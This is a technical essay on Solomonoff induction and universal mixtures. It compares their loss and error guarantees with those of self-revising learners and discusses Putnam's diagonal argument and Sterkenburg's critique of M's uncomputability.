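It also matters whether the learner or the universal machine is chosen first. Given a learner, we can design a universal machine that runs it after reading a single 1 and treats any input starting with 0 as an ordinary program. K(P) is then one bit, and every other program is only one bit longer. We could also design a machine on which the same learner takes a million bits. Sterkenburg makes a similar point about the complexity of a sequence. For two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol disappears as the sequence grows, but if the sequence is fixed first, we can choose machines that make the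 total difference as large as we like. He reports that many see this freedom as a main challenge to Solomonoff's theory. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) ranks formally identifying natural universal machines as the most important open problem in the field, and likely the hardest.

A reasonable response is to choose an ordinary programming language before anyone names a learner. This fixes the constant, but it can still be large. A learner whose compressed source code fills a megabyte may have a K(P) of about 8 million bits. If its loss is 0.01 bit per symbol lower than a simple rival's, the bound relative to the learner becomes tighter than the bound relative to the rival only after about 800 million symbols.

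### General learners have long programs

Starting with a short program keeps K(P) small, but Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves a limit on how powerful such a program can become by revising itself. In the paper, a predictor names the next bit instead of giving it a probability, and it learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

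For any computable predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor gets entirely wrong. A program runs the predictor on the bits so far, prints the opposite of its prediction, and repeats. This program is only a constant longer than the predictor's own, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn all sequences up to complexity n must therefore have a program of at least about n bits.

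Self-revision doesn't change this, because the second program runs the learner from its starting state and reproduces every rewrite. A 1,000-bit program cannot learn all sequences of complexity 10,000 by revising itself, however long it runs and however much code it writes. Any learner that can do this has a K(P) of about 10,000 bits or more, so the bound on M's extra loss is correspondingly loose.

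Legg also shows that a program only slightly longer than n bits is enough. The predictor stores one number, h, which counts the programs of n bits or fewer that go on printing forever. Before each forecast, it runs all programs of n bits or fewer in parallel until h of them have printed enough bits, then copies the next bit from the first one that agrees with the history. Storing h lets the predictor stop waiting for programs that will never print another bit. This number takes up nearly all of the predictor's length.

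The theorem is about learning *all* sequences up to some complexity, and a simple predictor can still learn some very complex ones. For example, the predictor that always answers 0 learns any sequence consisting of a million patternless bits followed by zeros. Legg also proves a stronger result: one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program produces the nth bit within 2^n steps, for all large enough n, so only sequences that are practically impossible to compute can require a long predictor.

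This makes the theorem matter much less for sequences that a real computer could produce. Given unlimited computing time, a learner can eventually succeed on them without a long program. But Legg's standard doesn't count the mistakes made before then, and a long program can reduce those. A program that starts with ten thousand bits of useful facts about a source can avoid up to about ten thousand bits of the loss that a shorter program would incur while learning them. A large K(P) can therefore give a learner an early lead of the kind that the bound permits.

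Legg also shows a limit on learners that adopt a new rule only after proving that it is good. For any level of complexity above some threshold, a consistent formal system that can express the claim cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to that level. Legg estimates the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system and machine. More powerful predictors exist, but a learner that required such a proof would never adopt one.

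### Close totals without close forecasts

M's extra loss is limited for all time, but its forecasts need not eventually agree with the learner's. Suppose that every bit of a sequence is 1, and that from the second bit on a learner gives the tth bit probability 1 − 1/t of being a 1. Its total loss after n bits is exactly log n, or 19.9 bits after a million. A second forecaster gives probability 1 to every bit being a 1, except at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it gives probability 1/2. It loses one bit at each of those positions, for a total of 19 bits after a million. Its total loss never exceeds the learner's, yet its forecast keeps returning to 1/2 while the learner's approaches 1.

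M doesn't behave this way on a sequence of 1s, because a very short program predicts that sequence perfectly. The example only shows that a bound on regret is too weak to guarantee agreement in general. The bound does guarantee agreement when the learner's total loss stays bounded forever, because M's does too, and both must then give probabilities approaching 1 to the bits that occur.

The forecasts of M and P also come to agree, with probability 1, if P itself generates the bits at random. Hutter and Muchnik show that the expected number of bits on which the two forecasts differ by at least ε is no more than (1/ε) × ln(1/w), where w is P's weight in M. They measure the difference by the Hellinger distance, which is about 0.01 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.4. With ε at 0.01, the bound is about 1,400 bits for a weight of 2^−20 and about 690,000 bits for a weight of 2^−10,000.

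A self-revising learner rarely faces data that its own forecasts generated. Sterkenburg mentions a reading of the convergence theorem that fits this situation better, in which each predictor in the pool assigns probability 1 to the mixture's forecasts converging to its own. This reading describes the learner's expectations, and the actual sequence may be one of the exceptions.

Hutter and Muchnik showed that, for some universal mixtures M, the exceptions include sequences that are Martin-Löf random relative to P. Such a sequence passes every effective statistical test of being typical of P. For the coin, this requires the proportion of 1s to approach one half. Equivalently, a sequence is random relative to P if M's total loss on it never drops more than some constant below P's. M's forecasts can therefore fail to converge to P's even on a sequence that looks typical of P.

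The counterexample uses the coin, and *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (P. Saarinen, 2025) sets out the same construction for other measures. The construction starts with the empty string and adds one bit at a time. It adds a 0 if M gives the longer string no more probability than the coin does, and a 1 otherwise. M's probabilities for the two extensions sum to no more than its probability for the current string, which is already at most the coin's, so if M gives one extension more than the coin does, it gives the other less. At every length, M's probability for the resulting string is therefore at most the coin's, and the sequence is random relative to the coin.

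Hutter and Muchnik then average M with a second semimeasure designed for this sequence. The average is also a universal mixture, since it dominates everything that M dominates. They prove that at least one of M and the average keeps missing the coin's forecast of 1/2 by more than a fixed amount, on a share of the bits that does not shrink to zero. Saarinen reports that Tor Lattimore and Hutter later showed that every universal mixture fails on some sequence that is random relative to the coin. Saarinen's thesis extends both results to computable measures whose forecasts stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1.

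All of this is consistent with the bound on total loss. On the sequence that Hutter and Muchnik construct, the coin's total loss after n bits of data is exactly n bits. M's total loss is at least n and at most n plus a constant. The same holds for the average, except that its total may be slightly below n. Whichever of the two keeps missing 1/2 must therefore assign more than 1/2 to some of the bits that occur and less than 1/2 to others, so that its gains and losses relative to the coin always cancel almost exactly.

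## What changes when success is not measured by log loss

The bound of about K(P) bits applies to log loss because total log loss depends only on the product of the probabilities a predictor gives to the bits that occur, and dominance limits how far M's product can fall below the learner's. Most other scores are not determined by this product. Suppose one predictor gives the two bits that occur probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, while another gives both of them 0.6. Both products are 0.36, so both total losses are 1.47 bits. But if each predictor must name the bit it considers more probable, the first is wrong once and the second never is.

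### Counting errors

Suppose a predictor guesses the bit to which it assigns the higher probability, and we count an error whenever the other bit occurs. M makes an error only when it assigned probability 1/2 or less to the bit that occurred, so each error adds at least one bit to its log loss. M therefore makes at most as many errors as its total log loss in bits, which is at most the learner's total log loss plus about K(P).

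The dominance argument also limits the errors of the universal mixture M when a learner P never errs, even if P gives only 0.51 to each bit that occurs and so loses nearly a bit every time. A slightly longer program can run P and give probability 1 to the bit P thinks more likely. That program loses nothing on the sequence, so M errs at most about K(P) times, however long the sequence is. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives the same one-bit-per-error argument for mixtures in general and shows that no better bound holds for every pool of sequences. For example, if a pool has 2^n equally weighted sequences, one for each string of n bits, any predictor errs n times on one of them, and n is also minus the base-2 logarithm of that sequence's weight.

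The bound is much weaker for a learner that sometimes errs. If the learner errs on 10% of rounds, a program that assigns probability 0.9 to the learner's prediction loses 0.152 bits when the prediction is right and 3.32 bits when it is wrong. The average is 0.469 bits a round, which is the entropy of a 10% error rate. M's loss is then at most 0.469 bits a round plus a constant. Since M loses at least one bit each time it errs, the proof only limits its errors to nearly 47% of rounds. If the learner errs on 11% of rounds, the limit rises to 50%. M could reach these limits only if all of its loss came from errors of exactly one bit each, and the proof does not show that M ever errs that often.

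### A mixture that follows the wrong predictor

A small pool can do this badly. Suppose that over 1,000 rounds, predictor A gives the true bit probability 0.51 on 900 rounds and 0.49 on 100. Predictor B gives it 0.9 on 600 rounds and 0.45 on the other 400.

| Predictor | Errors | Log loss per round | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.977 | 977 |
| B | 400 | 0.552 | 552 |
| Sharpened copy of A | 100 | 0.469 | 469 |

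An equal mixture of A and B has a log loss of at most 553 bits, over 420 bits less than A's. If the good and bad rounds are spread evenly, the mixture also makes all 400 of B's errors. When B errs, it assigns probability 0.55 to the wrong bit, while A assigns at best 0.51 to the right one. The mixture would favor the right bit in those rounds only if A's weight were more than five times B's, and by the end A's weight is about 2^−425 times B's.

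A learner that picked whichever predictor had more successes would soon settle on A and make about 100 errors. With only these two predictors available, selecting by success count instead of log loss avoids about 300 errors.

M's pool also contains the program in the table's last row, which runs A and assigns probability 0.9 to whichever bit A favours. Its log loss is 0.083 bits per round lower than B's, so if it is 40 bits longer than B, its weight overtakes B's after about 480 rounds. From then on, a mixture of A, B and this program guesses the same bit as A and is wrong in about 10% of rounds.

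Sharpening does not help on every sequence. Suppose every fifth bit is the opposite of the one M predicts, and every other bit is 0. M then errs on at least 20% of the bits. Two simple predictors do better. One always predicts 0, and the other predicts 1 on every fifth bit and 0 otherwise. They disagree on every fifth bit, so exactly one of them is right each time. In the long run, each is right on half of those bits and errs on 10% of all bits. Otherwise, one of them would keep beating chance on those bits by a fixed margin, and a sharpened copy of it would lose less than one bit on each, on average. M loses at least one bit on each, so the copy's advantage would eventually exceed what dominance allows.

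M therefore errs at least twice as often as a very simple predictor, and no constant bounds the difference. The sequence is not computable, since M would otherwise err on it only finitely often. As in Legg's proof, the same construction works against any forecaster that makes definite predictions.

### When a random source generates the bits

Few sources choose their bits to contradict M. Hutter considers a source that generates them at random from a distribution μ in the pool, with weight w. If a predictor that knows μ makes E errors on average, the mixture's expected number of errors is at most

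E + 2 ln(1/w) + 2√(E ln(1/w)).

For a source with a 20-bit program, ln(1/w) is about 13.9. If the informed predictor errs on 10% of rounds, the mixture makes at most about 263 extra errors in 10,000 rounds and about 2,380 in a million. The bound on its excess error rate therefore falls from 2.6 percentage points to 0.24.

The square root comes from rounds on which μ's forecast is close to 1/2. If μ gives probability 0.51 that the next bit is 1 and the mixture gives 0.49, the mixture predicts 0, but its chance of error rises only from 0.49 to 0.51. Such small differences can persist for a long time, because the weight limits only the sum of their squares. If μ gives probability 0.9, the mixture's forecast must be off by at least 0.4 to change its prediction, and this cannot happen often. Hutter shows that if μ's forecasts are always more than ε away from 1/2, the expected number of extra errors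 is at most ln(1/w)/ε². For the 20-bit source, if μ's forecasts are all 0.9 or 0.1, this limit is about 87 errors, however many rounds there are.

No predictor has fewer expected errors than the one that knows μ, so Hutter's bound also limits how far any self-revising learner can beat the mixture. This limit depends on the length of the source's program rather than the learner's, so a learner that starts with a million bits of useful facts about a simple source gains little from them.

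Hutter also proves that no predictor can do at least as well as the mixture in expected errors on every source in the pool and better on at least one. The mixture's predictions minimize the weighted average of expected errors over the pool, and such a predictor would have a lower average. A revision that leads to fewer expected errors than the mixture on one source must therefore lead to more on another.

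The bound has the same form for any loss with a fixed maximum, provided the forecaster's choices don't affect the bits. In Hutter's example, someone chooses between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 in sun and 0.3 in rain, and the sunglasses give a loss of 0 in sun and 1 in rain. The umbrella is the better choice unless the probability of sun exceeds 7/8, so small forecasting mistakes matter most when that probability is near 7/8 instead of 1/2.

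### When the source is missing from the pool

In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford construct a random source on which a Bayesian mixture keeps making too many errors because its pool does not contain the source. Their predictors are classifiers, which label each example 0 or 1. In one version, a good classifier errs on a random 10% of examples. Infinitely many bad classifiers are right on the easy 60% of examples and guess on the hard 40%, so each errs on 20%. Grünwald and Langford turn each classifier into a probability distribution by assuming that it errs at the same rate on all examples, much as in the sharpened copy of A. They then mix over both the classifiers and the possible error rates.

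After 1,000 examples, about 400 have been hard. Among roughly the first 2^400 bad classifiers, at least one has probably guessed right on all of them. If the kth classifier has a starting weight of about 1/k, this lucky classifier loses about 400 bits to its small starting weight, while the good classifier loses about 469 bits to its errors. The lucky one therefore ends up with far more weight, although it will still err on 20% of new examples. It will almost certainly make errors in the next 1,000 examples, but by then some classifier among the first 2^800 will have a perfect record.

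This happens at every sample size. Grünwald and Langford prove that, in a slightly adjusted version of the setup, the full Bayesian mixture's error rate also stays near or above the bad classifiers' rate. Their proof works for any bad error rate up to half the entropy of the good classifier's error rate, which is about 23% when the good classifier errs on 10%. They also use the one-bit-per-error argument to show that the mixture's average error rate cannot stay above the full entropy, 46.9%. The worst possible rate for such mixtures lies between those two figures.

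They describe a method that avoids the failure by scoring error rates directly. It picks the classifier with the lowest value of

observed error rate + √((ln(1/weight) + ln m) / 2m)

after m examples. At 1,000 examples, the lucky classifier scores about 0.38 despite its perfect record, because its weight is so small. The good classifier scores about 0.16 if its starting weight was substantial, so the method picks it.

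A program with access to coin tosses can simulate the source in this example, so M's pool contains that source once the data are coded as bits, and Hutter's bound applies. The example is therefore not evidence that M fails in the same way. A practical learner that revises a limited list of hypotheses is more vulnerable to this failure. Adding every mixture of the distributions to its list would not reliably help, because, as Grünwald and Langford note, the distribution closest to the truth in log loss may then make more errors than the best original classifier.

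### Losses with their own constant bounds

Some other losses also allow a constant bound on every sequence, but the predictors have to be combined differently. Vladimir Vovk's aggregating algorithm multiplies each predictor's weight by e^(−η × loss) after each bit, where η is a positive number chosen to suit the loss. Before each bit, it looks for a single forecast that satisfies the following condition whichever bit occurs:

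e^(−η × its loss) ≥ the weighted average of e^(−η × loss) over the pool.

*Mixability of Integral Losses* (2019) explains that a loss is mixable if, for some η, such a forecast always exists. With log loss in natural logarithms and η = 1, e^(−loss) is the probability the forecast gave to the bit. The weighted average of the forecasts then satisfies the condition exactly, and *Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* (2014) notes that the algorithm reduces to Bayesian updating.

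Multiplying the inequality over all rounds gives a version of dominance for the new loss. On every sequence, the algorithm's total loss exceeds that of a predictor with starting weight w by at most ln(1/w)/η.

Square loss is the squared difference between the bit and the forecast probability of a 1. It is mixable with η = 2, so the bound for a predictor with weight 2^−20 is about 6.9. Suppose the coin and the repeater have equal weights and assign probabilities of 1/2 and 3/4 to a 1. Any combined forecast between 0.616 and 0.618 satisfies the mixability condition, but the ordinary average, 0.625, is slightly too high.

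The constant bound on square loss therefore applies to a different combination from M, because M's weights depend on log loss. A learner that gives probability 0 to a bit that occurs drops out of M. Under square loss, the same mistake adds only 1 to its loss and multiplies its weight by e^−2, or about 0.14, and a few dozen good forecasts can more than offset that reduction.

Absolute loss, the distance between the forecast and the bit, is closer to counting errors, since it equals the chance of an error if the forecaster guesses 1 with the forecast probability. *Online Learning* (2019) proves that it isn't mixable. Two equally weighted predictors show why, one always forecasting 0 and the other always forecasting 1. A combined forecast p has loss p if the bit is 0 and 1 − p if it is 1, so mixability would require, for some η > 0, that e^(−ηp) and e^(−η(1−p)) both be at least (1 + e^−η)/2.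 But their product is e^−η, so the smaller is at most e^(−η/2), which is less than (1 + e^−η)/2.

Regret can then grow with the length of the sequence. On 10,000 fair coin tosses, every forecaster has an expected absolute loss of 5,000, while the better of those two constant predictors makes about 4,960 errors on average. So no forecaster can keep its regret relative to both below about 40 on every sequence, and this figure grows with the square root of the number of tosses. For a broader class of "weakly mixable" losses, Kalnishkan and Vyugin found in 2008 that a variant of the aggregating algorithm keeps regret within a constant times √T after T rounds, according to *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014).

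A forecaster that weights A and B by their errors avoids most of the 400 errors that their log-loss mixture made. Hutter quotes a bound from the theory of prediction with expert advice, which compares a forecaster with the best member of a finite pool on any sequence. For N predictors whose best member makes E errors, the forecaster's expected errors are at most

E + 2.8 ln N + 4√(E ln N).

For A and B, this is about 135. The forecaster must randomize its predictions, and whatever chooses the bits must be unable to foresee the random choices. Nobody can then construct a sequence that contradicts every prediction.

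### When only some bits count

A learner may also need to forecast only some of the bits. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of sorting films into colour and black-and-white. The sequence consists of film files, each followed by its label, and only the label forecasts matter. A short program might label every film correctly but give probability 1/2 to each bit of the films. If M's log loss on the films is a million bits lower than the program's, the dominance inequality alone would allow its log loss on the labels to be nearly a million bits higher.

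Bauwens and Kuznetsov study computable patterns that fix some of the bits, such as one in which every second bit repeats the bit before it. They rescale M's forecasts so that the probabilities of the two possible next bits sum to one. For some patterns, the total probability that M gives to the wrong bit, summed over the fixed positions, has no constant bound. Log loss, measured with natural logarithms, is always at least as large as the probability given to the wrong bit, so M's total log loss on the fixed bits has no constant bound either.

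The sum of the squared probabilities that M gives to the wrong bits does have a finite bound. M makes an error only if it gives the wrong bit a probability of at least 1/2, which adds at least 1/4 to this sum. M therefore makes only finitely many errors on the fixed bits, even when its log loss on them keeps growing. The proven bound is exponential in the length of the pattern's program, with a factor of about a trillion for a 20-bit program. For classifiers that run within a fixed computable time limit, the bound grows only as roughly the cube of the program's length.

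### Which claims about revision survive

When every bit is scored, how a universal mixture compares with a self-revising learner depends on the loss and on the source of the bits. In this table, P is the learner's measure and E is the expected number of errors made by a predictor that knows the source.

| Measure of success | On every sequence | When a source in the pool generates the bits |
|---|---|---|
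| Log loss | M loses at most about K(P) bits more than the learner | M's expected excess is also bounded by the source's program length |
| Errors, if the learner never errs | M errs at most about K(P) times | The same bound holds |
| Errors, if the learner errs at a steady rate | M can err at least twice as often | M's expected excess is at most of order √E |
| Square loss | A mixture built for square loss has constant regret | M's expected excess is bounded by a constant |
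| Absolute loss | A mixture of finitely many learners can have regret of order √T | M's calls have an expected excess of order √E |

If a scheme for rewriting selection rules provably keeps log loss low on some class of sequences, that guarantee carries over to M. A proof that the scheme errs on at most 10% of rounds does not carry over, because the class could include a sequence in which every fifth bit is the opposite of M's prediction, and M errs on at least 20% of the rounds in that sequence.

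## The mixture is not computable, so it is not one of the available learners

For log loss, the universal mixture M stays within a constant of every computable learner, including those that revise themselves. But M is not computable, and no program can provide the same guarantee. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the basic argument for this in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's main paper. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define by a formal rule how strongly evidence confirms a prediction. As Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Putnam took Carnap to be specifying a "universal learning machine" and argued that no such machine could exist.

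### Always the less likely bit

Putnam's diagonal argument, in its simplest form, uses the same construction as Legg's proof, but for predictors that give probabilities. After each forecast, a program writes down whichever bit the predictor gave a probability of 1/2 or less, choosing 0 if the two are equal, and feeds that bit back to the predictor. If the predictor is computable, so is the resulting diagonal sequence. The predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol, while a predictor with that program built in loses nothing. (If a program can calculate the forecasts only approximately, it may be unable to tell on which side of 1/2 one of them lies. It can then write down any bit whose probability it knows to be below 0.51, and the predictor still loses at least 0.97 bits each time.)

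The repeater's diagonal sequence is 01010101…, and the repeater loses 1,999 bits over the first 1,000 symbols. The learner that rewrites its selection rule after two misses loses about 417 bits, because it switches to rule S after one miss and stays with it.

That learner also has a diagonal sequence, 01100110…. It predicts the second and third symbols wrongly and rewrites its selection rule. It then keeps predicting wrongly, because repeats and changes now alternate, while the new rule always predicts a repeat after a repeat and a change after a change. It loses 1,999 bits on the first 1,000 symbols. A fixed predictor that gives probability 3/4 to the opposite of the bit two places back loses about 416. We could add this rule to the learner's stock, but the enlarged learner would have a new diagonal sequence, as would a learner that wrote such rules itself.

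Every computable learner, fixed or self-revising, therefore falls behind some computable predictor by an amount that grows without limit. Dominance shows that one uncomputable formula can stand in for all self-revising programs at once, but not that one fixed program can. A fixed program can copy any particular self-revising learner, but the copy has the same diagonal sequence.

M itself cannot be computable, for the same reason. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this by contradiction in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. If M were computable, its diagonal sequence would be too, and the program that prints the sequence would have some weight in M, say 2^−500. By dominance, M would then give every initial part of the sequence a probability of at least 2^−500. But M gives each symbol in the sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first 501 symbols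 a probability of at most 2^−501.

Putnam required two things of a universal method. It must eventually detect any computable pattern, and it must itself be computable. Carnap had doubts about the first requirement. One of Putnam's patterns was a sequence in which the prime-numbered positions are red, and Sterkenburg quotes Carnap's reply that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Carnap wanted to admit only laws of finite span, in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. If those symbols settle the next one completely, a program can list all such laws and mix them. The mixture still has a diagonal sequence, but that sequence follows no law of finite span, so it is no embarrassment to a method designed only for such laws. Putnam held that existing methods of inquiry can establish the prime-number law, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods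 must be able to as well. (He also thought that a method which accepts hypotheses as people propose them could meet both requirements, but such a method takes in more than the observed bits.)

### An escape that works for whole strings

Solomonoff's theory keeps Putnam's first requirement and relaxes the second. Sterkenburg explains how by comparing it with an older result about functions on whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the functions that always-halting programs calculate, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. An always-halting program could then calculate g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. But g differs from each fₙ at n, so the list is incomplete.

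No contradiction follows if the list also includes programs that never halt on some inputs. If g's program is the 50th entry, it calculates g(50) by first calculating g(50) and then adding 1, so it runs forever on that input. A program can produce this complete list.

Moving from computable measures to lower semicomputable semimeasures has the same effect. M, the mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, is itself lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class it dominates.

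But a learner has to issue forecasts, and M's forecast of a 1 after a string x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). A program can approach M(x1) and M(x) from below by running more and more programs and adding the weights of those that print the string. The table shows such a search through two discoveries, with probabilities in units of 2^−20.

| Latest discovery | Lower bound on M(x) | Lower bound on M(x1) | Estimated forecast of a 1 |
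|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| A 17-bit program that prints x1 | 18 | 12 | 0.67 |
| A 16-bit program that prints x0 | 34 | 12 | 0.35 |

The two lower bounds never fall, but the forecast rises and then drops. The estimates still converge if the search runs forever, so the forecasts are limit-computable. Leike and Hutter describe a program of this kind as an anytime algorithm. We can stop it at any time and read off an answer, which will be close to the correct one if the program has run long enough, but we don't know how long that is.

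### Why M's forecasts are harder than M

The table shows only that one obvious method fails to approach the forecasts from below, but Leike and Hutter proved that every method fails. Their proof uses a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it, yet M's forecasts of the repeats do not converge to certainty. Sterkenburg found another proof, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses and calls "much simpler and more elegant".

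Suppose a program could approach M's forecasts from below. We could run it in parallel on the histories 1, 11, 111 and so on, and watch its lower bounds on the forecast of another 1. M learns the sequence of endless 1s, so after enough 1s its forecast is above 1/2, and the program's lower bound eventually passes 1/2 too. When this happens for some history, we write a 0 after it. We then add 1s until a lower bound again passes 1/2, write another 0, and repeat.

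The resulting sequence is computable, so M's probabilities for its symbols should converge to 1. But M gave each of the infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2, which is a contradiction. The construction fails with the estimates that a program can produce, because an estimate that has passed 1/2 may drop back later. Sterkenburg notes that this is essentially Putnam's original argument. Putnam required only that, whenever a computable hypothesis is true, one can calculate how many more confirming observations will bring the probability of its next prediction above 1/2. He did not require a method's forecasts to be fully computable.

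Removing the programs that get stuck might seem to solve the problem. Leike and Hutter compare M with two modified versions.

| Distribution | Probabilities of strings | Next-bit forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable | Limit-computable |
| M, rescaled so that its forecasts sum to one | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| M, without programs that print only finitely many bits | Not limit-computable | Not limit-computable |

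The proofs of the last row's negative results use specially designed reference machines. To remove the programs that stop printing, we need to know which ones print forever, which is harder than knowing which ones halt. On the machine in the proof, the nth special program prints n + 1 ones and a zero, and then prints forever only if the answer is yes to the nth of a list of hard questions, such as "Does this program halt on every input?" The machine's other programs come in mirrored pairs, so they give that string and its mirror image the same probability. The two strings' total probabilities then differ by 2^−(n+2) if the answer is yes, and are equal if it is no. Guesses that converged on these probabilities would therefore yield guesses that converged on the answers, but no program can produce such guesses for every question of this kind.

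Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal model should be at least limit-computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approach anything beyond that level. M's forecasts meet this standard, and the third version's do not. Sterkenburg points out that we could drop the requirement of computability completely. In that case, he sees no clear reason to prefer M to a plain mixture of all computable measures, which has a more natural description and whose forecasts always sum to one.

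### The argument returns at every level

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction by arguing that it will succeed if any method can. Sterkenburg considers a similar defence of M, that it may do badly on some sequences but does nearly as well as any possible learner. This defence requires a class that we could reasonably call all the possible learners, and M must both belong to the class and be the best in it, up to a constant. Since a learner makes forecasts, it is natural to define the class by how hard the forecasts are to calculate.

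| Class of learners | Does one member stay within a constant of all the others? |
|---|---|
| Forecasts are computable | No |
| Forecasts are lower semicomputable | No |
| Forecasts come from a lower semicomputable semimeasure | Yes, M does |
| Forecasts are limit-computable | No |

Putnam's argument shows that the first class has no best member, and the argument with the inserted 0s shows the same for the second. The argument for the fourth uses a halting oracle, a device that determines whether any given program halts. A machine with this device could calculate any limit-computable forecast, so it could also write down the diagonal sequence for any limit-computable predictor. That sequence is itself limit-computable.

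M also loses at least a million bits on the first million symbols of its own diagonal sequence. A predictor with that sequence built in loses nothing, and its forecasts are limit-computable, like M's. Sterkenburg shows that the same result holds for predictors with stronger oracles, so allowing forecasts that are even harder to compute would not help.

Only the third class has a best member, and Sterkenburg says that this class hardly looks like a natural way to pick out the possible prediction methods. The class includes M, whose forecasts nobody can calculate, but leaves out other predictors whose forecasts are no harder to approximate. Sterkenburg adds that one could just as well say M fails both of Putnam's requirements as call it the best available compromise between them.

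Forecasting with M also requires deciding, before each bit, when to stop refining the estimate and commit to a number. If a program makes these decisions, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so it has its own diagonal sequence and lacks M's guarantee. If no program could make them, the forecaster is relying on something uncomputable, and the fact that a program can approximate M no longer helps much.

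### Whether the theory can guide a designer

There is a simple argument that someone designing a learner can take nothing from the theory of M. Suppose the pool contains every learner that anyone could build, and the ideal is to search the whole pool and follow whichever members have done best. Any machine that could carry out this search would itself be in the pool. But Putnam's argument shows that no computable learner can keep up with all the others, so nobody can carry out the ideal procedure.

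A machine that averages, favours short rules or rewrites itself is still a single member of the pool. For example, the mixture of 2,000 switching schedules did far better than the plain mixture of R and S on a sequence whose pattern changed halfway. A program can compute the schedule mixture, so it is one of the infinitely many terms in M. M adds only a further averaging over all programs, which no program can do.

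Both M and the schedule mixture eventually predict that sequence well. M does so because it gives weight to programs like the schedule mixture, whereas the schedule mixture uses only its 2,000 schedules. It would therefore also be misleading to explain the schedule mixture's success by calling it a rough version of M.

One reply to this argument is that M belongs to the pool of predictors it is compared with, so the argument is wrong to treat them all as weaker than M. The pool is the class of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, which includes M, as Wood and colleagues note when they define universal mixtures. M's guarantee therefore also applies to predictors of the same kind as M.

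The reply is correct about semimeasures, and it answers the complaint that M is compared only with weaker predictors. But semimeasures are "of the same kind" here if a program can approach their probabilities for whole strings from below. If we compare forecasts instead, M's are only limit-computable, and M is not the best limit-computable forecaster. Although M is the best semimeasure in its class, a designer can use only the members whose forecasts are computable, and M is not one of them.

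The argument describes M as a search, but the guarantee depends only on dominance. Wood and colleagues construct a semimeasure that also dominates the whole class but is not a universal mixture. One version gives each value of the first bit a probability of exactly 1/2, and gives every longer string half the probability that M does. A universal mixture always loses some probability to programs that print nothing, while this semimeasure loses none before the first bit, so it cannot be a universal mixture. It still has the same kind of guarantee because it dominates the class. But Putnam's argument applies to anything that dominates all the computable measures, so a designer cannot run this semimeasure either.

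The argument against M's usefulness depends on the pool containing every feasible learner. In a smaller pool, the mixture can be feasible without being a member. In the earlier example, no schedule makes the same forecasts as the mixture of schedules, but a short program can run the mixture. The guarantee that it loses at most 11 bits more than the best schedule is a good reason to run it. The mixture of Carnap's laws of finite span is similar. Dominance can therefore help the designer of a self-revising learner decide how to combine a limited list of prediction rules. The bound of about K(P) bits against all programs does not help with this, because it holds for a predictor that the designer cannot build.

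### The gold standard

Solomonoff knew that his method was not computable, but he wrote in 1997 that it could still "serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Sterkenburg compares this with ideal epistemology, the search for norms that real thinkers might approximate but could not fully satisfy. One way to approximate M is to limit the length of the programs considered and the number of steps each may run. A computer can then find every program that prints the observed bits within those limits, and forecast from them. As the limits grow, the forecasts converge to M's.

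Sterkenburg objects that *any* computable method counts as an approximation to M in this sense, if we choose the reference machine to suit it. For example, we could design a machine that uses the first bit of its input to decide what to do with the rest. If that bit is 1, the machine treats the rest as coin tosses and uses them to print bits with the repeater's probabilities. If it is 0, the machine waits a trillion steps and then runs the rest as an ordinary program. Waiting doesn't change what a program prints, so the machine is universal and defines a universal mixture. But if we limit each program to a billion steps, only the repeater has time to print anything, and the approximation forecasts exactly as the repeater does. We could do the same with a learner that expects every pattern to break as soon as it notices one.

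We can block the trick by fixing an ordinary programming language before anyone proposes a method, as we did to stop K(P) from varying. However, the reasons for choosing that language have to come from outside the theory, because the theory gives every universal mixture the same kind of guarantee. We also can't tell from the theory which approximations do better on realistic amounts of data. A longer search can move a particular forecast further from M's, as the table of lower bounds suggests. And however long the search, each approximation is computable, so it lacks the guarantee that was the reason for treating M as a standard.

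Sterkenburg thinks the advice to approximate M amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?" Proponents would also give simpler hypotheses more weight, but that advice has little content until someone chooses a code, because every computable predictor favours sequences that are short in *some* code. Sterkenburg recommends that designers instead think hard about which assumptions their learner makes and which kinds of data suit those assumptions.

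Sterkenburg applies this to research on neural networks. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute simple functions, as measured by a method based on a common compression algorithm. They suggested exploring a connection with the optimality of Solomonoff's method. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important, since it identifies a particular bias that seems to match real data. He doubts it helps to call this bias a proxy for a universal preference for simplicity, because M's optimality does not carry over to the network. Researchers may still have had good ideas while trying to approximate M, but he regards that as an empirical or psychological question.

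### Approximations that never come to agree

Defenders of Solomonoff prediction answer the complaint that M is not computable by pointing to its computable approximations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this undermines their answer to another standard complaint, that M depends on the choice of reference machine. They answer that the choice stops mattering in the long run, because if we rescale the mixtures for two machines into measures, each measure gives probability 1 to the two eventually agreeing about everything still to come. Neth objects that two computable approximations need not come to agree.

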